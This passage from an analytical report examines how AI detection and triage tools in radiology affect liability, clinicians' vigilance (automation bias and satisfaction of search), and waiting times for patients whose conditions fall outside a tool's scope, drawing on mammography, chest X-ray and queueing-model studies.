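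Real jurors hear evidence from both sides and argue with each other, so the percentages mean little outside the experiments. The differences between versions are more informative because the researchers randomly assigned people to each version. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

None of the participants judged a case with an unverified or out-of-scope finding, but the results suggest that unverified findings would expose radiologists to the most liability. Jurors became more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong, and an untested finding has no reliable error rate to give them. The word "unverified" might make jurors more lenient, but nobody has tested that. A coverage list with accuracy figures could help the radiologist, although the 1% in the experiment was the share of negative results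 that are wrong, which a jury can't work out from sensitivity and specificity alone.

The check after the report resembles the safer version of the second experiment because the radiologist first reads the image without AI. It also leaves a record of many dismissed discrepancies. If one of the 5,242 dismissed in the Dutch study had later proved to be cancer, the record would have shown that the software flagged it and that a doctor spent about three seconds on it.

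Baird worries about the effect on radiologists' judgment. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Radiologists under this pressure might order a CT scan for every unverified mark, so false alarms would lead to extra radiation and cost. Reading each scan twice would reduce the legal risk but take longer, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh that trade-off.

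### Findings that a manufacturer suppresses

If software detects a tumour but the manufacturer has set it not to report the finding, the company holds information that could save the patient. No US or EU rule seems to require the company to pass it on. US regulations require manufacturers to describe their algorithms' inputs and outputs to the FDA, so the agency may know what a model computes, but the clinician may not.

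A duty to disclose everything would be unworkable, because all such software suppresses something. IHE notes that a model may have internal thresholds that determine whether it reports a result, and that the regulatory process may fix them. Software with such a threshold suppresses a finding when a pneumothorax score falls just below it. Oxipit's software recognises hardened arteries and worn spines, but the company sensibly doesn't let them trigger a review, because missing them rarely matters.

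The harder case is a company that reports lung masses to radiologists in London but hides the same output from radiologists in Chicago. After a missed cancer, a patient's lawyer could argue that the company knew of the danger and failed to warn anyone. The company could reply that the statement of use excluded lung masses, that the FDA had never reviewed that output, and that displaying it would have been illegal. The last point is probably its best defence, but it is awkward for the regulator because it implies that the FDA's rules prevented the warning.

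The Emory group's view of a physician's responsibility doesn't help this patient, because a physician can review a finding only if the software shows it.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Manufacturers could tell regulators and hospitals which findings a model computes but doesn't display, without showing any patient's result. This goes a little further than Harrison.ai's request that the FDA track removed findings. A hospital in Chicago would then know that its five-finding tool could recognise lung masses, and could ask the company to join a study of that output.

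## Whether clinicians search less carefully when AI flags nothing

The FDA relies on radiologists to find anything outside a tool's scope, which works only if they read an unflagged image as carefully as they would without the tool. Most experiments on this involve mammography, and nearly all of them involve cancers that the software missed rather than findings outside its scope.

### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

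The most direct test, by Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI product from Lunit, which marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

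The group chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract of the study, lists 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, 14 that it missed, 14 healthy women with a false mark and six with a correct negative result.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For a typical reader, that meant recalling five or six of the 14 women for further tests instead of about ten. The readers' eye movements changed much less. The rate at which they fixated, or rested their gaze on one spot, fell by about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second.

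*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But a 6% change in gaze seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers that readers had found unaided. A fixation rate doesn't show whether a reader's eyes ever landed on the tumour, and some readers may have seen it and decided it was harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that fixations on the missed cancers were also shorter (0.54 seconds against 0.56), but the researchers' abstract gives that result for healthy women whose mammograms had false marks.

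The fixed order of the two rounds is a bigger problem. Every reader worked without AI first, so any other change over the six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. The results for healthy women whose mammograms the AI falsely marked suggest that this could matter. Readers recalled about 79% of these women in the first round but about 61% in the second (specificity rose from 21% to 39%), even though the AI had marked something suspicious. One healthy woman's mammogram had three AI marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI.

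Low scores may have reassured the readers. But the readers may also have simply become more reluctant to recall anyone, which would make them miss more cancers too. Recalls fell more for the missed cancers (32 percentage points) than for the healthy women (18 points), so general reluctance probably doesn't explain the whole result. A second group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the result it explains.

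The AI missed 35% of the cancers in this test because the researchers chose the cases that way. The study therefore can't be used to predict how many cancers a screening programme would lose, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison, since each reader saw the same cases in both rounds. Hall also mentions that the study used one company's software and that the readers had little experience with AI. More experience could teach them where the software fails, or it could make them trust it more. In an accompanying editorial, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worries about the second possibility, because radiologists used to a good system might not notice when an update makes it worse.

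### Faster reading of chest X-rays

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) covers ordinary work at a South Korean hospital, where eleven radiologists read chest X-rays from September to December 2021. They could see the AI results in October and December, but not in September or November. The software, again from Lunit, looked for eight findings, including pneumothorax, lung nodules and pleural effusion.

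The researchers analysed 18,680 X-rays. When the software found no abnormality, the radiologists took an average of 13.1 seconds with the result hidden and 10.8 seconds with it displayed. When the software found one, the times were almost the same (18.4 and 18.6 seconds).

The faster readings could equally reflect greater efficiency or less care. Shin and colleagues suggest that the AI result gave radiologists more confidence to report a normal X-ray quickly. They measured the time from opening the image to transcribing the report, so the 2.2 seconds saved may have come from less hesitation at the end rather than a shorter search. They didn't check the AI results or the radiologists' reports against CT scans, so it's unknown whether the faster readings missed more abnormalities.

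The X-rays also differed between the two periods, with the software finding an abnormality in 37.4% of them in the months with AI and 44.5% in the months without. Radiologists could see each image's highest abnormality score on the worklist, and the researchers suspect that some chose the easier cases. The researchers also excluded 2,472 readings that took longer than 51 seconds, to remove interrupted readings, but some of these may have been the most careful ones.

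The time saved was small. The radiologists read 5,699 unflagged X-rays with AI, so saving 2.2 seconds on each comes to about three and a half hours, or 19 minutes per radiologist over two months. Missing a single cancer through haste would outweigh that saving. Radiologists also don't always read faster with AI. Shin and colleagues cite a study of health checks by Kim and colleagues (2022), which also used Lunit's software. In that study, the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI, and the increase came from normal X-rays.

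Whether radiologists would speed up as much with a tool that covers one finding instead of eight is unknown.

### Experiments with planted errors

In an earlier study, the Brown University team behind the mock-jury experiments invented the AI results, so they could choose which ones would be wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists whether each of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the X-rays once without AI and then three times with results they believed came from real programs. The AI result was wrong for 12 X-rays, including four cancers labelled "Normal".

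Without AI, the radiologists failed to request a CT scan for those four cancers 2.7% of the time. With the false "Normal" result, they failed to do so between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the result. These figures are estimates from a statistical model and rest on very few readings. The team excluded one radiologist who had suspected the purpose of the study, which left five radiologists and 20 readings of the four cancers in each session. A rate of 33.0% equals about six or seven misses.

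As in Nottingham, the session without AI always came first. Here, though, the radiologists' errors shifted towards the AI result whether it was "Normal" or "Abnormal". On eight cancer-free X-rays that the researchers had labelled "Abnormal", unnecessary requests for CT rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5%. Radiologists who had merely become more reluctant to request scans by the second session would have made fewer of these errors. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the AI result itself changed their decisions than its size suggests. However, the radiologists saw the word "Normal" on the image and heard the experimenter read it aloud, which is much more explicit than a blank on a worklist.

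In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published the same year, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong AI suggestions, rather than of an AI that flags nothing. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so for 82.3% and 45.5%. Dratsch says in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that the effect on the experienced group surprised the team.

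The size of these drops should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers compared different mammograms instead of the same ones with and without AI, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Some of the wrong suggestions were also too high rather than too low. The experiment shows that experience reduces automation bias without removing it, but it offers only indirect evidence about how clinicians read an image the AI hasn't marked.

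### What older mammography software showed

Researchers had seen a similar effect twenty years earlier. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British readers 60 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, and the marks from a detection tool called R2 ImageChecker. They deliberately included many cancers that the tool had missed. The readers recalled so few of these cases that the researchers asked 19 other readers to look at the same mammograms without the software, to check whether the cases were too difficult.

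| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Put no mark on the mammogram (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |
| Marked only the wrong place (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked the cancer (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |

The cases were difficult, since readers without the software recalled fewer than half of the unmarked cancers. But readers with the software did much worse. A panel of experienced readers judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When the researchers excluded these, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

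The main weakness is that the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. The group with the software also recalled nine percentage points fewer of the correctly marked cancers, although that gap could be due to chance. If it reflected a general difference between the groups, subtracting it would leave a gap of 16 points on the unmarked cancers. Professional training doesn't obviously explain the remaining gap, because 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without.

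Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, later found a smaller effect with a stronger design. They reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers examined mammograms from 180 women with and without the software, in random order. The trial had found no overall effect on accuracy. The reanalysis covered 82 cancerous features in the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. With the software, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark a feature the software had not correctly prompted, and 1.6 points more likely to mark one it had. The trial's averages had hidden these opposite effects.

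The 4.7-point difference is probably a better guide to ordinary use of that software than the 25-point gap in the 2004 experiment, because it compares the same readers with and without the software, and the researchers hadn't filled the test with cases the software got wrong. It is a weaker guide to modern AI, which marks fewer false targets and which readers may trust more.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) report a far larger difference that is much harder to interpret. Eight readers re-read about 10,000 mammograms from 1996, first on their own and then with the software's prompts. They recalled 58% of the women with cancer whose mammograms had at least one prompt, but only 7% of those whose mammograms had none.

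Most of this difference may exist because faint cancers are hard for both software and people to see, not because readers trusted the software. The original screening in 1996 had detected only five of the 193 cancers without a prompt in the right place. Doctors diagnosed the others later, some after the next screening round three years on, so many may have been barely visible or invisible in 1996.

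Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the lack of a correct prompt did not mislead their readers, who recalled 29 of those 193 women anyway. That doesn't follow either, because the study has no figure for how many they would have recalled without the software. But the readers had to note any abnormalities before seeing the prompts, which should have limited the influence of a missing one.

### How the absence of a flag changes a decision

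Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Pilots can fail to act on a problem because the automatic system hasn't warned them, which psychologists call an error of omission. A radiologist who overlooks an unmarked cancer may be making the same kind of error, and Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways this could happen. The radiologist might stop searching too soon and never see the cancer, or might see something ambiguous, notice that the software hasn't marked it, and decide it is harmless.

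The faster chest X-ray readings and the slight fall in fixations in Nottingham are consistent with a shorter search. An Italian experiment shows that readers can also change their minds about something they have already seen. In the experiment, reported in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI results. When the AI result came first, the radiologists followed the wrong result in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they read the image first and saw the AI result second, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong result in 61 of 180 (33.9%). A shorter search can't explain those changes, because the radiologists had already reached the right answer.

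It can be reasonable for clinicians to rely on the absence of a flag. Alberdi and colleagues point out that older software put so many false marks on mammograms that the absence of a mark was often more informative than its presence. They later objected to the word "complacency", since readers may depend on the software as a natural response to a demanding task. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, only about one of the unflagged patients had a pneumothorax. It is sensible for a radiologist to spend less effort looking for pneumothorax on the unflagged images, even though this will occasionally harm a patient.

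Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, says in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cases when a disease is rarer. He puts the prevalence of breast cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%, while half or more of the patients in several of these experiments had cancer. Readers may therefore expect to find less on an unflagged image in routine work than in a laboratory test. But readers in a test face no consequences for a mistake, so they may rely on the AI more than they would with a real patient.

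Experience seems to protect readers better against an AI's false flags than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Of the scans the AI falsely flagged, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. The Nottingham readers were also experienced, and they too resisted false marks but missed unmarked cancers. This is probably because a skilled reader can examine a marked spot and reject it, but can discover a missed finding only by searching the whole image.

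### Studies that found little or no harm

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger eye-tracking study than the Nottingham group's, with a more favourable result. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them cancer cases, with and without an AI system. They were better overall at telling cancers from healthy breasts when they used AI. Sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and reading time hardly changed.

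The radiologists also looked at less of the breast with AI. The area around their fixations covered 9.5% of it, down from 11.1% without AI, while the time they spent on the cancers rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is fair when the AI has marked the right place. But the published averages combine cancers that the AI caught with any that it missed, so they don't show how the radiologists did when it was wrong. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Wolfe points out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists with AI, who "could have had more faith in this AI".

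Screening programmes also report benefits. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, although most mammograms in the AI group had one human reader instead of two. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. In the Swedish trial's full results, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that readers had missed, were 12% less common with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but a large increase in missed cancers should have made these cancers more common.

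These results are compatible with the experiments. Suppose that software marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and that the absence of a mark lowers readers' sensitivity on the other ten from 71% to 39%, as in Nottingham. The readers then miss about three more of those ten. If the marks help them find four more of the 90, the programme still finds more cancers overall. A trial that counts all cancers together would show a benefit, even though the women whose cancers the software missed were worse off than if their radiologist had worked alone.

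The same reasoning may explain the results of two papers that *Radiology* published a week apart in July 2026. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares the Nottingham study with one in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. He attributes the difference to who was reading beside the AI. The choice of cases probably matters at least as much, because the Nottingham figure of 39% comes only from cancers that the AI had missed.

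Radiologists can also be more sceptical of AI than of each other. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review a first opinion from either AI or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that they would correct it were about twice as high if it came from AI. This difference mostly reflects how readily they removed the AI's false marks. For AI and human first opinions combined, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first opinion had missed it (38%). The published table doesn't separate the cancers that the AI missed from those that radiologists missed.

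### From missed targets to other findings

Readers probably do worse on cancers the software misses than they would without it. The Nottingham, Brown and two Alberdi studies have different weaknesses, but all four found worse performance in these cases. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the estimates range from about 5 to 32 percentage points and the largest come from tests with unusual cases or few readings.

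It is also unclear how well this applies to triage tools for chest X-rays or brain scans. In the mammography experiments, the software could mark the image that readers were looking at. A triage tool flags cases on a list, and the radiologist may have forgotten that a case had no flag by the time the image opens. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a recent pilot study of chest X-rays, had only three readers, and its main analysis covered only cases that the simulated software had marked correctly.

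None of these experiments establishes how the software affects detection of out-of-scope findings, because the researchers scored readers on the condition it was designed to detect. The effect depends partly on why readers miss unmarked targets. If they see a possible cancer but dismiss it because the software hasn't marked it, a pneumothorax tool should have little effect on how they judge a broken rib, since the tool doesn't check for rib fractures. If they cut the whole search short, they could miss the rib as well. The patient with the broken rib would then face the risk of a shorter search with no chance of the tool flagging the fracture.

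## Whether patients with other conditions are missed or delayed

A radiologist using a pneumothorax tool might overlook a patient's broken rib, or open that patient's scan later because scans the tool had flagged went first. Nobody seems to have directly measured and published how often AI leads readers to miss findings outside its scope. The evidence on delay is better, because FDA scientists have modelled it and checked part of their model against hospital records.

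### What Ahn and colleagues measured

In *Association of Artificial Intelligence–Aided Chest Radiograph Interpretation With Reader Performance and Efficiency*, Ahn, Ebrahimian and colleagues came close to running the right experiment. In 2021 they asked six readers (two senior radiologists, two chest fellows and two trainees) to report 497 chest X-rays with and without Lunit's software, which looked for four findings, namely pneumonia, lung nodules, pleural effusion and pneumothorax. The readers did the two sessions in random order, four weeks apart, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Aided Interpretation of Chest X-Ray Improves Reader Performance and Efficiency* (2022). The random order avoids the main weakness of the Nottingham study, in which everyone read without AI first.

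*AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* (Morton, 2022) reports that readers' sensitivity rose with the software for all four of its targets. It rose from 79.2% to 96.5% for pneumothorax, from 56.7% to 62.9% for nodules and from 67.3% to 71.9% for pneumonia, but only slightly for pleural effusion, from 88.9% to 89.5%. The readers also saved 3.9 seconds per X-ray.

These results don't show whether the software affected how well readers spotted other findings on the images. Readers used a template to record the four target findings and their confidence in each, and the researchers calculated accuracy for those four. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* reports that the researchers also looked at some non-target findings, including the outline of the heart, fractures, pleural thickening, collapsed areas of lung and calcium around the heart.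 But Morton's account gives no figures for how often readers found these with and without the software. The template may also have drawn readers' attention to the four targets in both sessions, which would make any effect of the software on other findings harder to detect.

Even a small drop in detection of other findings could outweigh the benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 patients had a pneumothorax. If the software helped detection as much as it did for these readers, they would find three or four more of the 20. In the same example, 136 X-rays showed a different important finding but were not flagged. If the readers' detection of those findings fell by 2.5 percentage points, they would miss three or four more of them, cancelling the numerical gain. The two kinds of miss aren't equivalent, because a missed pneumothorax can kill within hours, but some of the 136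 patients could have cancer.

### How often an X-ray shows something else

*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* shows how many patients could be affected. The study covered 784 adults who had a chest X-ray in a Madrid hospital's emergency department in autumn 2022. The hospital's software looked for five findings: nodules, lung opacities, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and fractures. A senior radiologist also recorded three groups of findings that the developer had not trained the software to detect.

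About 16% of the X-rays showed an abnormality in the middle of the chest, such as an enlarged heart, a hiatal hernia or a widened upper mediastinum (the space between the lungs). About 20% showed surgical material, such as staples, stents or metal heart valves, and another 20% showed other lung findings, such as over-inflated lungs. Each group was more common than any of the five targets. The most common target, lung opacity, appeared in 14% of the X-rays.

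Many of these findings weren't urgent. A metal valve is a sign of past treatment, and the patient's doctors usually know about it. Most of the abnormalities in the middle of the chest were enlarged hearts, which often develop over years. But a widened upper mediastinum can be a sign of a torn aorta. The study doesn't separate the findings that would have changed a patient's treatment from those that wouldn't. One X-ray could also fall into several groups, so adding the percentages would exaggerate the problem.

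The study also doesn't measure misses. The researchers tested the accuracy of a trainee who assessed only the five targets and never saw the AI's results. In the hospital's routine work, radiologists looked at the X-ray before the AI result, which should give some protection. But the doctors who had ordered the X-ray could see the AI's analysis as soon as they opened the image. If it showed no abnormality, they might have relied on it before the radiologist's report arrived.

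### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists overlooked second abnormalities long before AI. A radiologist who spots a pneumothorax may miss the broken rib that caused it. This effect is called satisfaction of search. The name suggests that readers stop looking once they have found an explanation, though they may also keep looking less carefully. Researchers can test for the effect by showing readers the same images with and without an added abnormality, such as an artificial lung nodule, and comparing how often they find the original one.

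An AI flag could have a similar effect, because it gives the reader a finding before the search has properly begun. It might also do the opposite, because a reader who can confirm the pneumothorax quickly has more time to check the ribs.

The available evidence is indirect. In the South Korean study by Shin and colleagues, seeing an AI finding hardly changed the radiologists' reading times, which suggests that a flag doesn't usually end the search early. But the time spent checking the AI's finding could have hidden a shorter search of the rest of the image. In the eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, however, radiologists with AI spent longer on the cancers and looked at less of the breast. This is consistent with marks drawing attention away from other areas, although the researchers didn't test whether readers missed anything there.

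Ahn's study is mildly reassuring. According to HospiMedica, 351 of the 497 X-rays had a target finding. Morton's figures add up to 538 target findings, so many X-rays had more than one. Since the readers' sensitivity rose for all four targets, a flag for one can't have stopped them from finding the others very often. However, the software could flag the second target too. A broken rib wasn't a target, so a patient with a pneumothorax and a broken rib would have had a flag only for the pneumothorax.

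Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, divide the possible effects of AI on breast radiologists' biases into evidence-based and theoretical ones. They classify automation bias as evidence-based and AI's influence on "satisfaction of report", the habit of accepting an earlier report without looking afresh, as theoretical. An AI result shown before the reader looks at the image resembles an earlier report, so this bias could matter for out-of-scope findings too.

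For a pneumothorax tool, the absence of a flag is probably the bigger concern because it applies to more patients. Of the 150 patients in the example who had a different important finding, 136 had no flag and 14 had a false one. Satisfaction of search could affect those 14 and any of the 19 correctly flagged patients who also had a second condition, so its effect on each patient would have to be much stronger to cause as many misses. It could still be serious for accident victims, who often have several injuries.

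### How triage moves waiting time between patients

Triage software saves time for one patient by making others in the queue wait longer. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the FDA's earlier queueing model to patients whose condition no tool is designed to detect, in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. They write that, as far as they know, nobody had quantified this delay before.

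Suppose that one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random. Reading times vary around an average S of 10 minutes, with many short readings and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The radiologist is busy for a share ρ of the time, here 80%. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait is

W = ρS / (1 − ρ) = 8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes

Now suppose that a triage tool flags a share f of the scans. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand and then reads any flagged scans before the unflagged ones. If flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read, the model's formulas simplify to

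W₊ = ρS / (1 − fρ) for flagged scans

W₋ = W₊ / (1 − ρ) for unflagged scans

The 8 minutes in the numerator (ρS) is the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one, counting the wait as zero when the radiologist is free. Dividing by 1 − fρ adds the wait for flagged scans already in the queue. Dividing again by 1 − ρ adds the wait for unflagged scans ahead of the new one and for flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it.

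| Scans flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if unflagged | Average for all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 10% | 8.7 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 40% | 11.8 minutes | 58.8 minutes | 40 minutes |

The average wait for all patients stays at 40 minutes. With 10% of scans flagged, unflagged patients wait only 3.5 minutes longer, because the delay is spread over many people. With 40% flagged, they wait almost 19 minutes longer. The pneumothorax tool in the earlier example flagged 11% of scans, which is close to the first case. The second case is also realistic, since the eight-finding software in the South Korean study found an abnormality in 37% to 45% of X-rays. Several narrow tools on one worklist could have the same effect.

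How long triage delays unflagged scans depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. With 40% of scans flagged and the radiologist busy half the time, triage raises the average wait for an unflagged scan from 10 minutes to 12.5. If the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, the wait rises from 90 minutes to about 141. Whether radiologists interrupt a reading matters less. In the earlier model by Thompson and colleagues, they stop reading as soon as a flagged scan arrives. With 10% of scans flagged, the wait is 0.9 minutes for flagged scans and 44.3 for unflagged ones. With 40% flagged, the waits are 4.7 and 63.5 minutes.

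A false flag shortens the wait for a patient with an out-of-scope condition. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, the 136 unflagged patients with a different important finding would wait nearly 4 minutes longer than without the tool, while the 14 with a false flag would wait about 31 minutes less. The average delay across all 150 is only about half a minute, but an unflagged patient who needs urgent treatment would still wait nearly 4 minutes longer.

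### Strokes that no tool looks for

Mastrianni and colleagues apply their model to three causes of stroke. A hospital has one tool for blockages in the brain's large arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and the skull. It has no tool for subarachnoid haemorrhage, another kind of bleeding around the brain, which can be fatal. The researchers assume that subarachnoid haemorrhage is more urgent than subdural haemorrhage, so triage can wrongly put a patient with a subdural haemorrhage ahead of one with a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

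In the simulations, patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage wait significantly longer when the hospital uses the two tools. The simulation inputs allow a rough estimate of the delay. Each scan takes 30 minutes to read, the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and the two tools together flag about 23% of scans. Without triage, the average wait is two hours. If the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one and treats all flags as equally urgent, the formulas show that patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage wait about 20 minutes longer on average, while patients with either of the two target conditions are seen about 80 minutes sooner.

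The trade-off may well be worthwhile, because the two target conditions are much more common in the model. But a hospital that looked only at those conditions would see large time savings for both and miss the delay for other patients. The researchers therefore argue that anyone assessing a triage tool's benefits and risks should include patients outside its target group. They work for the FDA, but the agency's rule for triage tools doesn't require this.

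A less specific tool can sometimes reduce the delay for patients with other conditions. The subdural tool analyses the same CT scans that show subarachnoid haemorrhage, so as its false flags increase, it mistakenly moves more patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage up the list. In the simulations, these patients eventually wait less than they would without the tool, while the tool saves less time for patients with subdural haemorrhage. A manufacturer that makes its tool more specific could therefore increase the wait for some patients with other urgent conditions.

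Several assumptions probably make the delays look larger than they would be in a big hospital. The researchers modelled a single radiologist to estimate the largest likely effects, and they chose the mix of scans themselves because they found no published figures. Hospitals also have other ways of identifying urgent patients. A doctor who suspects a subarachnoid haemorrhage can phone the radiologist to ask for an immediate reading, so the patients most at risk are those with an urgent condition that nobody suspects.

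### What happened at a Chicago hospital

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with records from the University of Chicago. The records covered 11,252 CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lung, taken before and after the hospital introduced Aidoc's triage tool for that condition.

| Average time from scan to first report, patients with a clot | Before | After | Observed saving | Saving predicted by the model |
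|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 29.6 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The saving outside working hours was not statistically significant. The predictions fit reasonably well, but the researchers didn't have an exact record of how many radiologists were available. They assumed three, in line with what the department's radiologists told them. With four, the predicted saving during working hours would have been close to zero. The study was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

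The study reports times only for patients with a clot. But the delay for everyone else must have been small, because patients with a clot accounted for only 0.3% of the examinations these radiologists read. A 22-minute saving for those patients, spread over the rest of the queue, delays each other patient by well under half a minute on average, even allowing for false flags and the longer time these scans take to read. The tool analysed only one type of CT scan, so it could not flag most of the queue.

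This suggests that one tool for an uncommon condition delays other patients very little in a large department with a mixed workload. It is much weaker evidence about a small hospital at night with one radiologist and several tools. The time saved for target patients also varies widely. Thompson and colleagues review studies of lung clot triage at other hospitals. The results range from no significant change to a fall in the median time to report an unexpected clot from more than five days to about two and a half hours. None of these figures measures how much longer patients with other urgent conditions waited.

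### Standalone studies in place of reader studies

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai calls for standalone studies in place of reader studies, which it describes as costly and often unlike real clinical practice. It adds that clinicians routinely check the AI's recommendations, so a well-designed test of the software alone can provide strong evidence.

The American College of Radiology told the FDA that the relevance of reader studies "may diminish" if only people qualified to interpret the images themselves are allowed to use a tool, because these users already have the expertise that the rules assume. The college suggested that the agency could then replace the requirement for better reader performance with standards for the software's own accuracy. This was advice on what to do if the FDA granted Harrison.ai's exemption, not a general call to abandon reader studies.

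Both arguments are stronger for false flags than for missed findings. The Nottingham readers were qualified too, but with AI they found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed than they did without it. A standalone study can't detect this kind of change because no clinician takes part.

Companies rarely score out-of-scope findings in reader studies today, so replacing those studies would remove little existing evidence about such findings. But regulators would lose the easiest opportunity to collect more.

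Harrison.ai is right that reader studies take a lot of work. Bettinger, Lenczner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Performance of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Algorithm*, had nine readers assess 900 chest X-rays with and without the tool Rayvolve, a total of 16,200 readings. They tested the software alone by running it on 1,500 X-rays. *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* describes a smaller study in which twelve physicians read 230 X-rays twice, or 5,520 readings.

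By contrast, standalone results are enough to estimate delay. The queueing model needs a tool's sensitivity and specificity, which companies already submit, and some figures about the hospital. The FDA's scientists have made their software freely available. The agency could ask every maker of a triage tool to estimate the delay for patients with other urgent conditions in a quiet hospital and a busy one, which would cost the company very little.

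### A reader study that counts other findings

A study of a pneumothorax tool could use 24 readers from the groups that will use it, including emergency physicians if the company plans to sell to them. Each reader would report every X-ray with and without the tool, at least four weeks apart, and half would start with the tool. They would write a full report in their own words, because a form that listed only pneumothorax would discourage them from mentioning anything else. The researchers would score the whole report against a list of important findings they had agreed on in advance, using CT scans where possible.

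| What the X-ray shows | Number | Tool's output | What the study would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another important finding, no pneumothorax | 100 | No flag | Whether readers miss more when the tool flags nothing |
| Pneumothorax and another important finding | 100 | Flag | Whether a flag causes satisfaction of search |
| Pneumothorax only | 50 | Usually a flag | Whether the tool helps with its target |
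| Neither | 150 | Usually no flag | Whether readers report more false findings |

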